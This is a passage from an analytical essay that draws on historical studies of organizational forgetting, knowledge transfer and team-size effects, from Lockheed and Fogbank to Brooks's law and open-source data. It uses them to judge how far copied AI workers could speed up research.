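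Experience also carried over only partly from one version of the plane to another. In 1978 Lockheed began building a model with a shorter fuselage in the same plants. About 70% of its experience with the older models applied to the new one, so the first of the new planes took about 25% more labour than another plane of the older type would have. The 70% figure is the least stable of Benkard's estimates, but he treats it as an upper limit on what would carry over to an entirely different aircraft.

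A footnote in his paper mentions that Lockheed twice moved production of the P-3, a naval patrol plane. The first move, in the middle of a production run, was disastrous for the program. The second, between two runs, did little harm, perhaps because the workforce had to relearn much of the job anyway.

### How much the wartime shipyards forgot

The best-known estimates of forgetting come from the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded that the yards lost their know-how very quickly. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a newsletter post, quotes a summary by Hidalgo that gives their estimate as 15% to 25% a month and a later estimate by the economist Peter Thompson as 3% to 6%.

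At the earlier rates, a yard that stopped building ships would have 3% to 14% of its experience left after a year. At the later rates, it would have 48% to 69%, similar to Lockheed's 61%.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used original records from the National Archives and accounted for changes in what the yards were building. He found much less forgetting than earlier studies had, and possibly none. Argote and her colleagues had found no evidence that turnover caused the losses they measured.

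The shipyards may also have learned less than people thought. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) examined Calship, one of the largest yards, where output per worker had risen impressively. Equipment per worker had also risen, and quality had fallen, as measured by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. Some of the apparent learning was therefore the result of more machinery and hastier work.

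The L-1011 is better evidence that organizations forget, because Benkard had data for each plane and a period in which output fell and rose again. But it is one program with an unusual union contract, so we shouldn't assume that a research laboratory loses 4% of its know-how every month.

### A new shift at a car plant

A car factory can keep most of what it learns even when new people do the work. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) studied an assembly plant that was starting production with a new, team-based process. Average defects per car fell by more than 80% in the first eight weeks, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

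A second shift started work seven weeks after the first, and its members had trained by watching the first shift for a week. It started with most of the benefit of what the first shift had learned. If the know-how had been held mainly by the first shift's workers, the second shift should have started with many more defects and followed the same learning curve.

Levitt and colleagues conclude that workers were important for acquiring the knowledge but did not retain most of it. The plant had systems for measuring and improving productivity. When a worker noticed that a part often went in crooked, for example, the plant could change the tool or the instructions, and whoever did that job next would benefit without knowing about the problem.

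However, the second shift worked on the same line while the first shift was still there to answer questions. The study therefore shows that a plant can replace its line workers with little loss, but it did not test what would have happened if the engineers who maintained the process had left too.

Aircraft and car production probably differ because of how often workers repeat a task. A car worker does the same job many times in a shift, so people soon notice a recurring fault and can fix it. Some airliner assemblies took workers as long as four weeks. Research is more like building airliners, since researchers may run a large experiment only once.

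### Copying a laser

Factories can keep their equipment when workers leave, but laboratories trying to reproduce another group's work often start with only a description. Collins and Thorne's example of an unwritten skill, keeping a lead short in a carbon dioxide laser, comes from a study Collins began in 1971, when British laboratories were trying to copy the TEA laser, a Canadian invention.

For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, and later visited five laboratories in North America. The laser was small and fairly cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody he spoke to had built one using written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser,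 or had hired someone from one. Four of the twelve main links between laboratories involved people moving for a long period.

Part of the difficulty was deliberate. A scientist at the laboratory that invented the laser said the laboratory's articles contained enough detail to prove it had done the work but never enough for others to repeat it. British universities saw one another as competitors. Some answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they didn't know to ask about. Only a government defence laboratory helped nearly everyone, and it was far enough ahead to have little to fear from the others.

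The laser was also hard to copy because even the experts did not know which details mattered. One expert had four conflicting theories of how it worked. One group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it work, and gave up.

Experts also passed on requirements that turned out to be unnecessary. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to machine electrodes this precisely failed. Meanwhile, another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one did so with pieces of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that sharing the discovery that rough electrodes worked could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

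Collins found only a few laboratories to study, and the laser was new. By the time he published, a journal had printed instructions detailed enough to include part numbers, and an American university was trying to follow them, though it had already telephoned the authors to check the tolerances. His results are best read as evidence about the first few years of a technique, before anyone understands it well enough to write good instructions, and much AI research is done at this stage.

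### Nuclear weapons that nobody tests

In a 1995 study of nuclear weapons designers, which they summarized in The Independent, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether a whole field could lose its know-how. When the United States set up Los Alamos during the Second World War, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy once the country had the plutonium or uranium. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

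Nuclear weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that computer programs could not replace the judgement they had formed by designing weapons and seeing them tested. If countries stopped designing and testing for long enough, the people with this judgement would retire and leave only documents and programs. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world might then, in a sense, have "uninvented" nuclear weapons, or at least lost confidence that they would work.

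The designers' testimony is useful but not neutral, since they had reason to consider themselves hard to replace. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, its weapons laboratories gave new designers other ways to learn. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes how the laboratories obtained some of the world's most powerful supercomputers to simulate explosions and continued underground plutonium experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. They used this work to recruit and train a new generation of designers.

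Senior managers still said that the weapons' reliability ultimately rested on expert judgement. Nobody can say how the new designers' judgement compares with that of the old ones, because the only complete test would be to explode a weapon. The case shows that a laboratory can keep a skill alive at great expense, but it does not show whether the laboratory kept all of it.

### What nobody knew about Fogbank

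The US government had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a warhead material. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the NNSA knew in advance that it lacked the knowledge, experts and facilities, and had listed making Fogbank among the program's highest risks. The NNSA also had a plan to deal with the risk but did not carry it out properly. Fogbank is therefore not a pure case of forgetting, though it is often cited as one.

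The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* reports that after the failure in March 2007, the NNSA made Fogbank a top priority that September under the name "Code Blue," and failed again. The NNSA's own account, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduced, dates the start of successful production to spring 2008.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts the technical explanation given in a Los Alamos journal article. Engineers had reconstructed the old process, but the new material was not right. They eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity essential to the final product. A cleaning process removed that impurity from the modern version of the ingredient. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had depended on the impurity without knowing it.

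So the government had lost the retired workers' experience, which better records or earlier hiring could have preserved. It had also lost a feature of the old supply chain that nobody had known about. Interviewing every retired worker would not have revealed that feature, though a stored sample of the old ingredient might have.

GAO also describes a cheaper solution to a similar problem. The NNSA failed to produce a substitute for a critical material in another weapon, the B61 bomb, but then found that bombs it was taking out of service contained enough of the original to reuse. An organization that can't remake something can sometimes use old stock until it runs out.

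### Moving a chip process to a new plant

Chipmakers face unknown details whenever they open a plant, because hundreds of steps affect one another in ways nobody fully understands. Intel developed each new process at one plant and then moved it to several others. At first the receiving plants could choose newer machines or make improvements, and they often took a long time to match the original plant's yield, the share of chips that work. *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* (1998), by the Intel engineer Chris McDonald, describes Intel's solution, a method called Copy Exactly.

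Under Copy Exactly, a new plant had to reproduce everything that might affect the process, down to details such as the piping, unless this was impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. Engineers then compared the new plant with the original at each stage, from the gases and chemicals going in to the performance of the finished chips. If one plant later changed something, the others had to make the same change. Plants that followed the method could match the original's yield from the start.

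Copy Exactly works even when nobody knows which details matter. A plant that copies the cleaning of every ingredient will also copy an essential impurity, but it will copy every unnecessary precaution too. Engineers following this rule would have kept machining precise electrodes and never tried banister rail. The method also needs an original that still works, which the Fogbank engineers did not have. In addition to copying, Intel had engineers from the receiving plants spend time working at the original one.

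TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had a harder task when it built its first advanced American plant, in Arizona. It announced the project in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed production to 2025, saying too few local workers had the skills to install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. It had already sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for training, many for a year or more.

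Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that the plant's yields in early production were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan, citing the head of TSMC's American business. So the process worked after the move, and the delay came largely from building and equipping the plant. But TSMC moved people as well as documents and machines, so this does not show that documents and machines alone would have been enough.

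### Star analysts and surgeons

If know-how belongs to individuals, people should perform as well at a new employer as at their old one. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) tested this in *Can They Take It With Them?* with investment bank analysts, who study companies and recommend which shares to buy. The magazine *Institutional Investor* ranks the best analysts each year by polling their clients.

Star analysts who changed employers performed worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. The decline was largest for those who moved alone or went to a firm with weaker resources. Stars who moved between firms of similar quality performed worse for two years. Those who moved to a better firm or brought colleagues with them did not perform significantly worse.

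Some decline in performance is to be expected, since people often change jobs after an unusually good year. That alone would not explain why the performance of analysts who brought their colleagues did not decline. Part of each star analyst's performance probably depended on particular colleagues and on the firm's resources, although banks that hire whole teams may also give them more support.

Surgeons allow a neater comparison because some work at several hospitals during the same period. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, compared death rates among heart surgeons' patients in Pennsylvania, adjusted for how ill the patients were. A surgeon's patients at a given hospital were less likely to die when the surgeon had recently done more operations there. More operations at other hospitals brought no significant improvement.

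Each surgeon had the same training and manual skill at every hospital. Huckman and Pisano suggest that surgeons become familiar with a hospital's staff, equipment and procedures, though they call the evidence preliminary. Hospitals may also send more patients to surgeons who already do well there, which would account for part of the pattern.

### What would change if workers could be copied

The cases differ mainly in whether anyone had used what the workers learned to change equipment or procedures. The car plant had made such changes, and new workers benefited within a week. At Lockheed, much of the know-how stayed with people and faded when they moved. The laser builders recovered what they needed through visits and hiring, while the NNSA had to fund years of experiments.

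A company would avoid some of these costs with an AI worker it could copy and keep indefinitely. The table applies only if such a worker retains what it learns on the job, which most models could not yet do in late 2026.

| Case | What copying could prevent | What the copies would still face |
|---|---|---|
| L-1011 airliner | Losses from layoffs and job changes | Relearning part of the job for each new model |
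| Liberty ships | Little, if the yards forgot almost nothing | The temptation to cut quality in order to raise output |
| Car plant | The second shift's week of training | Finding each fault for the first time |
| TEA laser | Secrecy between competing laboratories, if one company ran all the copies | Details whose importance nobody had noticed |
| Nuclear weapons | The loss of judgement when designers retire | Designs that nobody can fully test |
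| Fogbank | The retirement of everyone who had made it | An essential impurity that nobody knew about |
| Chip plants | Long periods of training abroad | Construction, and installing equipment |
| Star analysts | The separation of colleagues when one of them moves | Weaker resources at the new firm |
| Surgeons | Separate practice at each hospital, if copies pool what they learn | Differences between hospitals' staff and equipment |

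Copying AIs helps most where know-how was lost because people left. It would have been valuable at Lockheed, and the results for analysts who moved with their colleagues support Patel's idea of copying whole teams. Copying helps much less where the missing knowledge was in a material, a machine or another organization.

Comparing today's models to an employee who never leaves also overstates what they retain, because a copy's unrecorded lessons disappear with its session. A company that runs thousands of short sessions therefore has, in effect, far higher turnover than Lockheed ever had. It will do badly if it relies on each copy to rediscover the same faults, but it can do well if, like the car plant, it turns each discovery into a change to its code, tests or instructions, as OpenAI's team did with its repository.

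Developers also replace all copies of a model at about the same time, but no factory in these studies replaced its whole workforce at once. The new model is usually more capable, which may more than make up for the lost know-how. A company could also have the new model work alongside the old one for a while, much as the second shift watched the first. This would cost little more than the computing, whereas TSMC had to move hundreds of people across the Pacific.

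Most of these studies measured work that people repeat, such as assembling planes or performing heart surgery. Only about 70% of the experience from building one version of an airliner carried over to another version, and less may carry over between research projects. That would make both an experienced AI copy and an experienced human researcher less valuable on a new project. Experienced staff therefore probably have the greatest advantage on long projects that continue earlier work.

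Copying could also make an organization less likely to discover that an accepted requirement is unnecessary. Builders of the TEA laser learned that rough electrodes worked well enough because different laboratories tried different things, sometimes out of ignorance or lack of money. Copies that start with the same belief about the electrodes may all try to machine them precisely. A company could instruct some copies to ignore the accepted requirements and test cheaper alternatives, but it would have to give them time and equipment for experiments that may fail.

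## What more people and more specialists do to engineering output

An organization can lose know-how when people leave, but new people also create work, because it has to train them, divide the tasks again and keep more people informed. Forecasts with thousands of AI copies assume an enormous addition of labour, so it matters why human teams find it hard to grow. Some of the reasons are human limits, such as slow learning, limited memory and concern for one's career, which AI copies may not share. Other reasons come from the structure of the work and would affect any group of workers.

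### Adding programmers to a late project

Frederick Brooks managed OS/360, an operating system for IBM's computers, during its design in the mid-1960s. More than 1,000 people worked on it at its peak. It was late and cost several times the estimate. Brooks (1975) concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He admitted that this rule, now known as Brooks's law, was an outrageous oversimplification.

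Brooks objected to measuring work in man-months because the unit implies that people and months are interchangeable. They are interchangeable when workers can divide a job without talking to one another, as in picking cotton. Extra people don't shorten a job in which each step depends on the last. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. Programmers can divide their work, but they have to train newcomers and tell one another what they are doing.

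In Brooks's worked example, a manager expects a job to take 12 man-months and gives it to three programmers for four months. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. Nine man-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. An experienced programmer spends a month training them, and during that month only the other two make progress. That leaves seven man-months of work for five people with one month to go. The manager also has to divide the work into five parts instead of three, which wastes some of the finished work and lengthens testing. Brooks concludes that the product is as late as if the manager had added nobody.

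This result depends heavily on the month of training. If the manager could add two AI workers that already knew everything the experienced programmers knew about the project, the five workers would need 1.8 months for the remaining nine man-months of work. They could meet the deadline if dividing the work again took less than one man-month.

Training is therefore the most human part of Brooks's law, because a company could train one AI worker and copy it.

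Testing would be harder to speed up than coding. Brooks gave a third of a software schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. AI copies that made coding instantaneous would shorten such a project by only a sixth. AI can plan and test too, but Brooks thought extra people often could not speed up debugging, because programmers have to do much of it in sequence.

### Counting the links

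If every worker has to coordinate with every other, n workers need n(n − 1)/2 links, because each worker has n − 1 colleagues and each link joins two workers. Three workers need 3 links and four need 6. A company can reduce the number by putting workers in groups of ten, putting the groups' leaders in groups of ten, and so on.

| Workers | Links if everyone coordinates with everyone | Links with groups of ten at every level |
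|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 |
| 30,000 | 449,985,000 | 149,988 |

Replacing 1,000 people with 30,000 AI copies would multiply the number of workers by 30 and the number of possible links between pairs of workers by about 900. If the company organized its workers into groups of ten, it would need only about five links per worker at either size.

The disadvantage of a hierarchy is that information has to travel further. Among 30,000 workers, a message between two distant groups could pass through eight leaders, any of whom might leave out an important detail. Leaders also have to answer questions. *A Model of the Babbage Firm* (Gans, 2025) summarizes economist Luis Garicano's theory that workers handle routine problems and refer unusual ones to specialists higher up. This means that each person doesn't have to learn everything, but finding the right specialist takes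 time that people could have spent on production.

A company can also design the product so that workers have less to discuss. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas proposed dividing a program into modules that hide their inner workings from one another. Programmers then have to agree only on each module's interface, meaning what it accepts and returns. Brooks at first preferred to let every programmer see all the details, but in the 1995 edition of his book he wrote that Parnas had been right. AI copies that see all the details would be more likely to write code that relies on something another copy is about to change. A company may still be tempted to show them everything, because they can read faster than people.

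Brooks's favourite remedy was the "surgical team," which he took from Harlan Mills of IBM. One excellent programmer designs and writes a part of the system, and nine others help, for example by testing it, building tools or keeping records. If 200 people worked in 20 such teams and only the chief programmers had to agree on the design, the number of pairs who had to coordinate on it would fall from 19,900 to 190.

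Brooks knew that a single small team would be too slow to build a very large system. OS/360 took about 5,000 man-years. He imagined a team of ten people, each seven times as productive as an ordinary programmer, whose productivity rose by another factor of seven because they had fewer colleagues to talk to. That team would still have needed ten years to build OS/360, and the product might have been obsolete by then.

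Working faster would change this calculation more than adding people would. If the ten could think and write 50 times as fast, they would finish ten years of work in about ten weeks, apart from time spent waiting for computers. A company with fast copies might therefore do best to use few of them on each problem. Copies would still need links with each other, because parts that depend on each other have to fit, whoever makes them. But much of the effort in each link comes from people having to meet, explain and remember.

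### Output in open-source projects

Open-source software projects are well suited to testing how team size affects output, because each recorded set of changes, called a commit, shows who changed what and when. Two research groups with ties to ETH Zurich analyzed commit records and reached opposite conclusions.

In *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) studied 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day periods and compared the number of commits with the number of active developers. Output grew roughly as the number of developers to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers produced about 2.5 times as much. The effect was weaker in large groups.

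Sornette and colleagues suggest that one developer's change can set off others, for instance by drawing attention to a bug. They also describe an explanation that requires no cooperation, which is that a few developers make a huge share of the commits and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If that is the main reason, the result does not apply to copies of a single model, which all have the same ability.

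Ingo Scholtes and his colleagues studied 58 large projects with more than 30,000 developers in total and found that the more people a project had, the less each of them produced. Researchers call this the Ringelmann effect, after Maximilien Ringelmann, who described it in 1913. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) cites growing coordination overhead as one of the causes.

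Maillart and Sornette replied in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) that the results differed because the two groups had chosen different kinds of projects. Of their own 164 projects, 134 had fewer than 50 developers, while Scholtes had chosen only projects with at least 50. Gut and Goldman tested this explanation in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) by applying each group's method to both sets of projects, leaving out the few they could not analyze. The table gives the number of projects in which output grew faster than team size.

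| | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's method | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Scholtes's method | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

The choice of method affected the results much more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. Sornette's group seems to have averaged only the statistically significant results, which removed many periods when team size made little difference. Scholtes's group started from each project's first commit, when developers often upload code they had already written, which makes small early teams look far too productive. When Gut and Goldman corrected both biases and used all the projects, the gap between the methods fell from 99 percentage points to 49.

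Part of the remaining gap may come from how the researchers counted people. Sornette's group counted developers active in the same five days. In a busy week before a release, more people are active and each makes more commits, even if neither causes the other. Scholtes's group counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days, including people who made one small change and never returned.

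*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev, Scholtes and colleagues, 2022) chose its projects more carefully. It sampled 201 projects from across the range of team sizes, from 2 to 1,711 members, and removed the largest and smallest commits to exclude most uploads of old code. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling team size reduced output per member by 22% to 30%.

A team twice the size would then produce 1.4 to 1.56 times as much. This implies an exponent of about 0.5 to 0.6, close to the values several takeoff forecasters assume for λ. The agreement is encouraging, but these projects differed in many ways besides size, and team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in output per member. Lines of code and commits are also poor measures of research progress.

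The result is weaker than Brooks's law, because larger teams still produced more in total. Brooks was writing about adding people suddenly to a late project, while open-source projects usually grow over years. His law could hold for the first weeks after an expansion, and an exponent of 0.6 could hold over the long run.

Gote and colleagues also found that developers produced less when a larger share of their edits changed other people's code. The developers probably had to work out what that code did before they could safely change it, and AI copies would have the same difficulty with undocumented code.

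The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, repeated the analysis on a smaller set of the projects, using four different programs to extract the data. Output per member fell with team size in all four datasets, but by different amounts. They also retested a 2015 finding that code had more bugs where outside newcomers were more active. The finding held with only one of the four programs, so it is weak evidence that turnover harms software.

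Company data are less clear. Gut and Goldman describe a study of industrial software projects that mostly found no reliable gain or loss from size. They also cite research on small open-source projects that found higher productivity when a few developers did most of the work and others contributed occasionally, an arrangement similar to Brooks's surgical team.

Some of the measured loss probably comes from motivation. A volunteer on a large project may do less because somebody else is likely to do the work. None of these studies can separate this effect from the need to coordinate, so we don't know how much of the 22% to 30% would apply to AI copies.

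### More researchers and harder ideas

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper finds the same pattern of rising effort and falling research productivity in other industries, products and firms.

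It would be easy to conclude that the extra researchers got in one another's way. But chips may also have become harder to improve once engineers had made the easier improvements. A simple version of the equation that economists use includes both explanations:

- Growth rate of chip density = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is the number of researchers and A is chip density. As in the takeoff models, λ represents crowding and β represents the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If density grows at a steady rate, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β. The table shows what an 18-fold increase in researchers implies for three values of λ.

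| λ | How much harder improvements became | Immediate speed-up from 30 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 times | 30 times |
| 0.6 | 5.7 times | 7.7 times |
| 0.2 | 1.8 times | 2 times |

All three rows fit the history of Moore's law equally well. We can use that history to estimate the ratio of λ to β, which is about 5 if density doubled every two years while the number of researchers rose 18-fold over about four decades. The ratio helps predict whether progress can continue, but it is of little use for predicting what would happen if a company suddenly had 30 times as many researchers. That depends on λ alone, at least until ideas become harder to find.

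To separate the effect of adding researchers from the effect of changing technology, economists need cases in which the number of researchers changed sharply while the technology stayed about the same. Such cases are rare because human research staffs usually grow slowly, alongside the technology. Companies also hire more researchers when a field looks promising, so extra researchers can appear more productive than they are.

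*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many published estimates of λ and found an average of about 0.2. If that value applied to AI copies, a thousand times as many copies would make progress only about four times as fast, even with unlimited computing. Davidson and Houlden link to this meta-analysis but use 0.6.

The average is too uncertain to settle the question. Sequeira and Neves found signs of publication bias, which arises when journals favour some results over others. Estimates tended to be higher when economists measured research effort by labour or used instrumental variables, a technique meant to separate cause from effect. They were lower in samples that included only rich countries.

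These estimates also describe whole economies, in which rival companies often work on the same invention in secret and only one gets the patent. A company that ran all the copies could tell each one what the others were trying, so it should be able to avoid much of this duplication. But copies of one model are likely to think of the same ideas. Although secrecy and competition for credit are features of human institutions, copies would also be limited by a shortage of promising ideas to try at any one time, and by improvements becoming harder to find, whoever is looking.

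### Why researchers specialize

Dividing intellectual work among specialists can save money even when nobody is short of knowledge. Gans recounts the inventor Charles Babbage's description of how Gaspard de Prony organized the calculation of mathematical tables in France. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight people turned them into numbers, and sixty to eighty more did the additions and subtractions. Most of the last group knew no other arithmetic, yet they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. Babbage pointed out that the employer avoided paying an accomplished mathematician to do addition.

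The same reasoning applies to AI. A company can give simple steps to a small, cheap model and save its best model for the hard ones. It would still have to divide the work and check the results, as de Prony did.

Modern researchers also specialize because nobody has time to learn everything. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute something new. People respond by studying longer, choosing narrower fields and working in larger teams. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl note in *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2019) that researchers do now receive their PhDs at older ages and work in larger teams.

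Those trends have other possible causes, such as costlier equipment or more competition for jobs. The end of the Soviet Union provided a better test, because it suddenly gave Western mathematicians access to a large body of unfamiliar research. In *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis found that teams grew more in the fields of mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strong than in those where they had been weak, and that mathematicians in the first group became more specialized. Theoretical mathematicians need little equipment, so this is good evidence that more knowledge leads to larger teams.

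Agrawal and colleagues use a simple model to show a drawback of specialization. One researcher can use only a share of the world's knowledge, and that share shrinks as knowledge grows. For example, if a researcher can use the square root of the total number of ideas, they can use 10 ideas out of 100 (10%) but only 20 out of 400 (5%).

In this model, new ideas come from combining old ones. Ten ideas have 1,024 possible combinations (2^10), counting single ideas and the empty set, and twenty have more than a million. Two specialists who each know a different ten ideas can examine about 2,000 combinations working separately, while one person who knew all twenty could examine all of the million-plus. Most combinations are worthless, but some of the useful ones will mix the two fields, and the specialists can find those only by working together.

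The burden of knowledge comes mainly from the limits of human memory and lifespan. Like Hidalgo's personbyte, it applies to AI copies mainly where knowledge is too new or too private to be in their weights. Copies would therefore have much less need for teams of specialists to cover published research, although a copy that knows two fields may still miss a useful connection between them.

### Large teams and small teams

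If knowledge requires larger teams, their size may affect the kind of research they do. In *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 and concluded that small teams more often opened new directions, while large teams more often developed existing ideas.

Their measure of disruption depends on what later papers cite:

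- D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. Suppose six papers cite only the study, two cite both the study and its references, and two cite only the references. The study's score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score near 1 suggests that the study replaced earlier work, and a score near −1 suggests that it built on it.

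Wu and colleagues found that differences between topics explained only a small part of the pattern. The same scientists tended to produce less disruptive work when they were in larger teams, which makes it less likely that the pattern exists simply because small teams attract more original people.

Later researchers found problems with the measure. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argued that scores fall as reference lists grow longer, because later papers then have more chances to cite both a study and its references. When they accounted for this and other factors, the effect of team size was very small, and among teams of about eight or more authors, larger teams scored slightly higher. Holst and colleagues pointed to a database problem in related work on disruption over time. If a paper's reference list is missing from the database, b and c are both zero, so the paper gets a perfect score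 as soon as anyone cites it.

The evidence is therefore too weak to conclude that large groups of AI copies will be unoriginal. Even if the pattern is real, its causes may be specific to humans. Members of a large team have to agree on a plan, and people with careers to protect may agree most easily on a safe one. Some projects, such as building a bigger telescope, also need large teams because they develop an existing idea. A company worried about this could divide its copies into small teams and let each follow its own plan, though it would have to pay for more experiments.

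### Products that mirror their makers

Dividing people into teams also affects what they make. In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organizations produce designs that copy their own patterns of communication. In his example, eight people wrote two compilers, programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. The compiler written by five of them ran in five phases, and the one written by the other three ran in three.

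Conway reasoned that two parts of a system can work together only if their designers have agreed how. Designers who do not talk to each other are unlikely to connect their parts, even if doing so would improve the product. The boundaries between teams then become boundaries in the product, and knowledge silos form along them. This idea became known as Conway's law.

MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin tested whether an organization's structure shapes the structure of its product. They compared programs that do the same job, such as two spreadsheets, where a company had made one and a scattered open-source community had made the other. They predicted that people who rarely meet would build more separate modules, and in every pair the open-source program was more modular. The communities may also have chosen modular designs so that strangers could contribute, in which case the product shaped the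 organization too.

In a wider 2010 review of 102 studies, Colfer and Baldwin found that the structure of a product matched the structure of the organization that built it in 69% of cases. The match was strongest inside single companies and weakest in open collaborative projects. Developers in such projects can often see the whole product and learn from the code what others are doing, so they can build closely connected parts without talking much.

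Conway's law would apply to AI copies because its main cause is that parts have to fit together. If a company gives a thousand copies separate tasks based on its old departments, they will probably reproduce the old divisions in what they build. But copies that share a code repository are more like open-source developers, so direct messages may matter less to them. A company can also regroup copies much faster than it can move people between departments.

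### Missing a change in how the parts fit

Organizations that have divided their work to suit one design can have trouble when the design changes. *Architectural Innovation* (1990), by Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark, distinguished changing a product's parts from changing how the parts fit together. A company that makes ceiling fans, for example, already understands motors and blades. A portable fan uses similar parts, but their sizes and positions affect one another in new ways.

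Henderson and Clark studied manufacturers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that line up a circuit pattern with a silicon wafer. The leading company in one generation of aligners usually lost its lead in the next, even though the new machines often used parts it knew well.

Kasper Instruments was a leading maker of aligners that pressed the pattern against the wafer. Canon then introduced a successful machine that kept a tiny gap between them. Kasper's engineers examined it and dismissed it as a copy of their own machine. They had missed how much Canon had changed the way the parts worked together to control the gap. When customers complained that Kasper's machine was inaccurate when used with a gap, the company blamed customer error.

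Henderson and Clark attribute this to how organizations learn. Once a design is settled, engineers stop discussing how the main parts relate and concentrate on improving each one. They organize teams around the parts and learn which questions to ask other teams and which information to ignore. These habits save time until the relationships between parts change. The habits then keep engineers from seeing the change, and nobody is responsible for looking for it.

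The aligner industry was small, and managers at the failing companies may have made other mistakes. The explanation still matters for AI copies because it concerns know-how that a company has kept. Copies that inherit an organization's task lists, tests and documentation also inherit its assumptions about which parts affect each other, and preserving all the old routines could make this problem worse.

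Engineers may also resist a new design that makes their expertise less valuable. AI copies would not have that motive, and a company could ask some of them to examine a rival's product without first reading the old documentation.

### Knowing whom to ask

Even an organization that divides its work well performs badly if its members don't know who can answer their questions. In 1995 Diane Wei Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote tested the value of this knowledge by having groups of three students assemble part of a radio. Some groups had trained together, while the members of other groups had trained individually. A week later, the groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes.

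Later experiments suggest that students who trained together benefited from knowing their particular partners, not simply from liking one another or having learned to cooperate. Moreland and his colleagues trained students in groups and then moved them into new ones. These students did no better than students who had trained alone.

In 2000, Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky trained students individually but gave them written information about how good each partner was at different parts of the task. These groups did about as well as groups that had trained together. So at least for a short and simple task, people can learn who is good at what from written information instead of shared experience.

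A research laboratory is much harder to describe than three students with a radio. Its members' skills change, and they may exaggerate what they know or keep quiet about what they don't. They learn whose judgement to trust by working together for years. Some of this difficulty comes from the workers being human, but workers of any kind still have to find the right source when none of them can hold all the knowledge alone.

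Copies of one model start with the same skills, so which copy another one asks for help matters only after they have worked on different problems. A company could then use software to keep an up-to-date directory of what each copy has worked on, which few human organizations manage to do. The directory would be useful only if the copies accurately recorded what they had learned.

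## What the records of large laboratories and firms show

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, produced the transistor, the Unix operating system and the first plans for a cellular network, despite having to organize thousands of specialists. *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (Gertner, 2026) reports that it employed about 15,000 people in the late 1960s and 25,000 in the early 1980s, when it spent about $2 billion a year. The later workforce was nearly as large as the 30,000 AI researchers in Davidson and Houlden's example. But small groups made several of the lab's most important inventions, so we can't tell how much its size mattered without knowing what everyone else was doing.

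### Thirteen people in a laboratory of 11,000

*The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962) reconstructs the history of the transistor at Bell Labs from laboratory records, letters and conversations. Bell Labs had about 11,000 employees when Nelson wrote, of whom only about 500 were research scientists and engineers. About 13 people had played a major role in the work that led to the transistor.

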